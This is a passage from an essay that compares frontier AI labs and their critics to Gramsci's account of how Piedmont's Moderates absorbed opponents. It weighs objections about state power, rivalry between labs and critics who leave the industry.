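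### Companies, states and rivals

A frontier lab has no army or police, and a government can overrule it. Critics who lose inside the company can go to an attorney general, a court or a legislature, as former OpenAI employees did. Those who lost to Piedmont had no higher authority in Italy to turn to.

Reis gives the best material for a Gramscian reply, drawing on the political economist Susan Strange to argue that large corporations now exercise power much as states do, and that governments would often rather use them than restrain them. If the Moderates could lead their opponents before they had an Italian state, a company could in principle lead its critics too.

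This shows that a company can have hegemony over its critics, but not that it can do everything the Moderates did with Piedmont's army behind them. In 2026 the American government could declare Anthropic a security risk and get Google to adjust safety settings on request. The state holds that kind of power, and can use it to help the critics or, as the Pentagon did, to push a company to drop limits the critics wanted. The objection holds against any claim that frontier labs rule as the Moderates did after 1861.

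The labs also compete, which ought to help critics, since those who lose at one can join another. They disagree about some things too. On the day *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, Meta's chief scientist signed it, while the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that preaching AI doom and centralised regulation was the greater danger, according to Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026).

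But Italy had rival states too, and Piedmont gained followers by taking in exiles from the others. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Leike now works at Anthropic, where he is listed as a signatory of the July statement (akrolsmir). A critic who changes labs can get away from a particular manager or policy, but still works under the same business model, because all the labs share it. Rivalry can even make objections easier to reject, since Google could point to the terms its competitors had accepted. The Gramscian reply works here, and the existence of rivals does little to weaken the comparison.

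### Leaving

Critics can also leave, and they keep what they have learned. Coxon joined Anthropic and was denouncing it four months later. If absorption is this easy to undo, "absorption" may be the wrong word for it.

Italians also changed sides, including the intellectuals who joined the parties of the Left in the 1890s, but this did not impress Gramsci. He would have asked what the people who left the labs had joined. The AI Futures Project is a small research group, Turner was unemployed when he wrote his account, and Coxon asked former colleagues to call for "different conditions" without naming an organisation that could win them. Gramsci's "vigorous antithesis" requires an organisation with its own programme, and a few critics with large audiences are not such an organisation.

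The objection still stands for individuals. Kokotajlo worked inside the industry and became one of its most effective opponents, which shows that joining a lab doesn't have to make a critic ineffective for long. His case doesn't show whether a movement can recover in the same way, and the movement may have less time than Italy's did. The drift to the Left in the 1890s came about thirty years after unification. Kokotajlo estimates about a 50 percent chance that companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028. Once they do, researchers will no longer gain leverage by threatening to leave, because the companies won't need their work.
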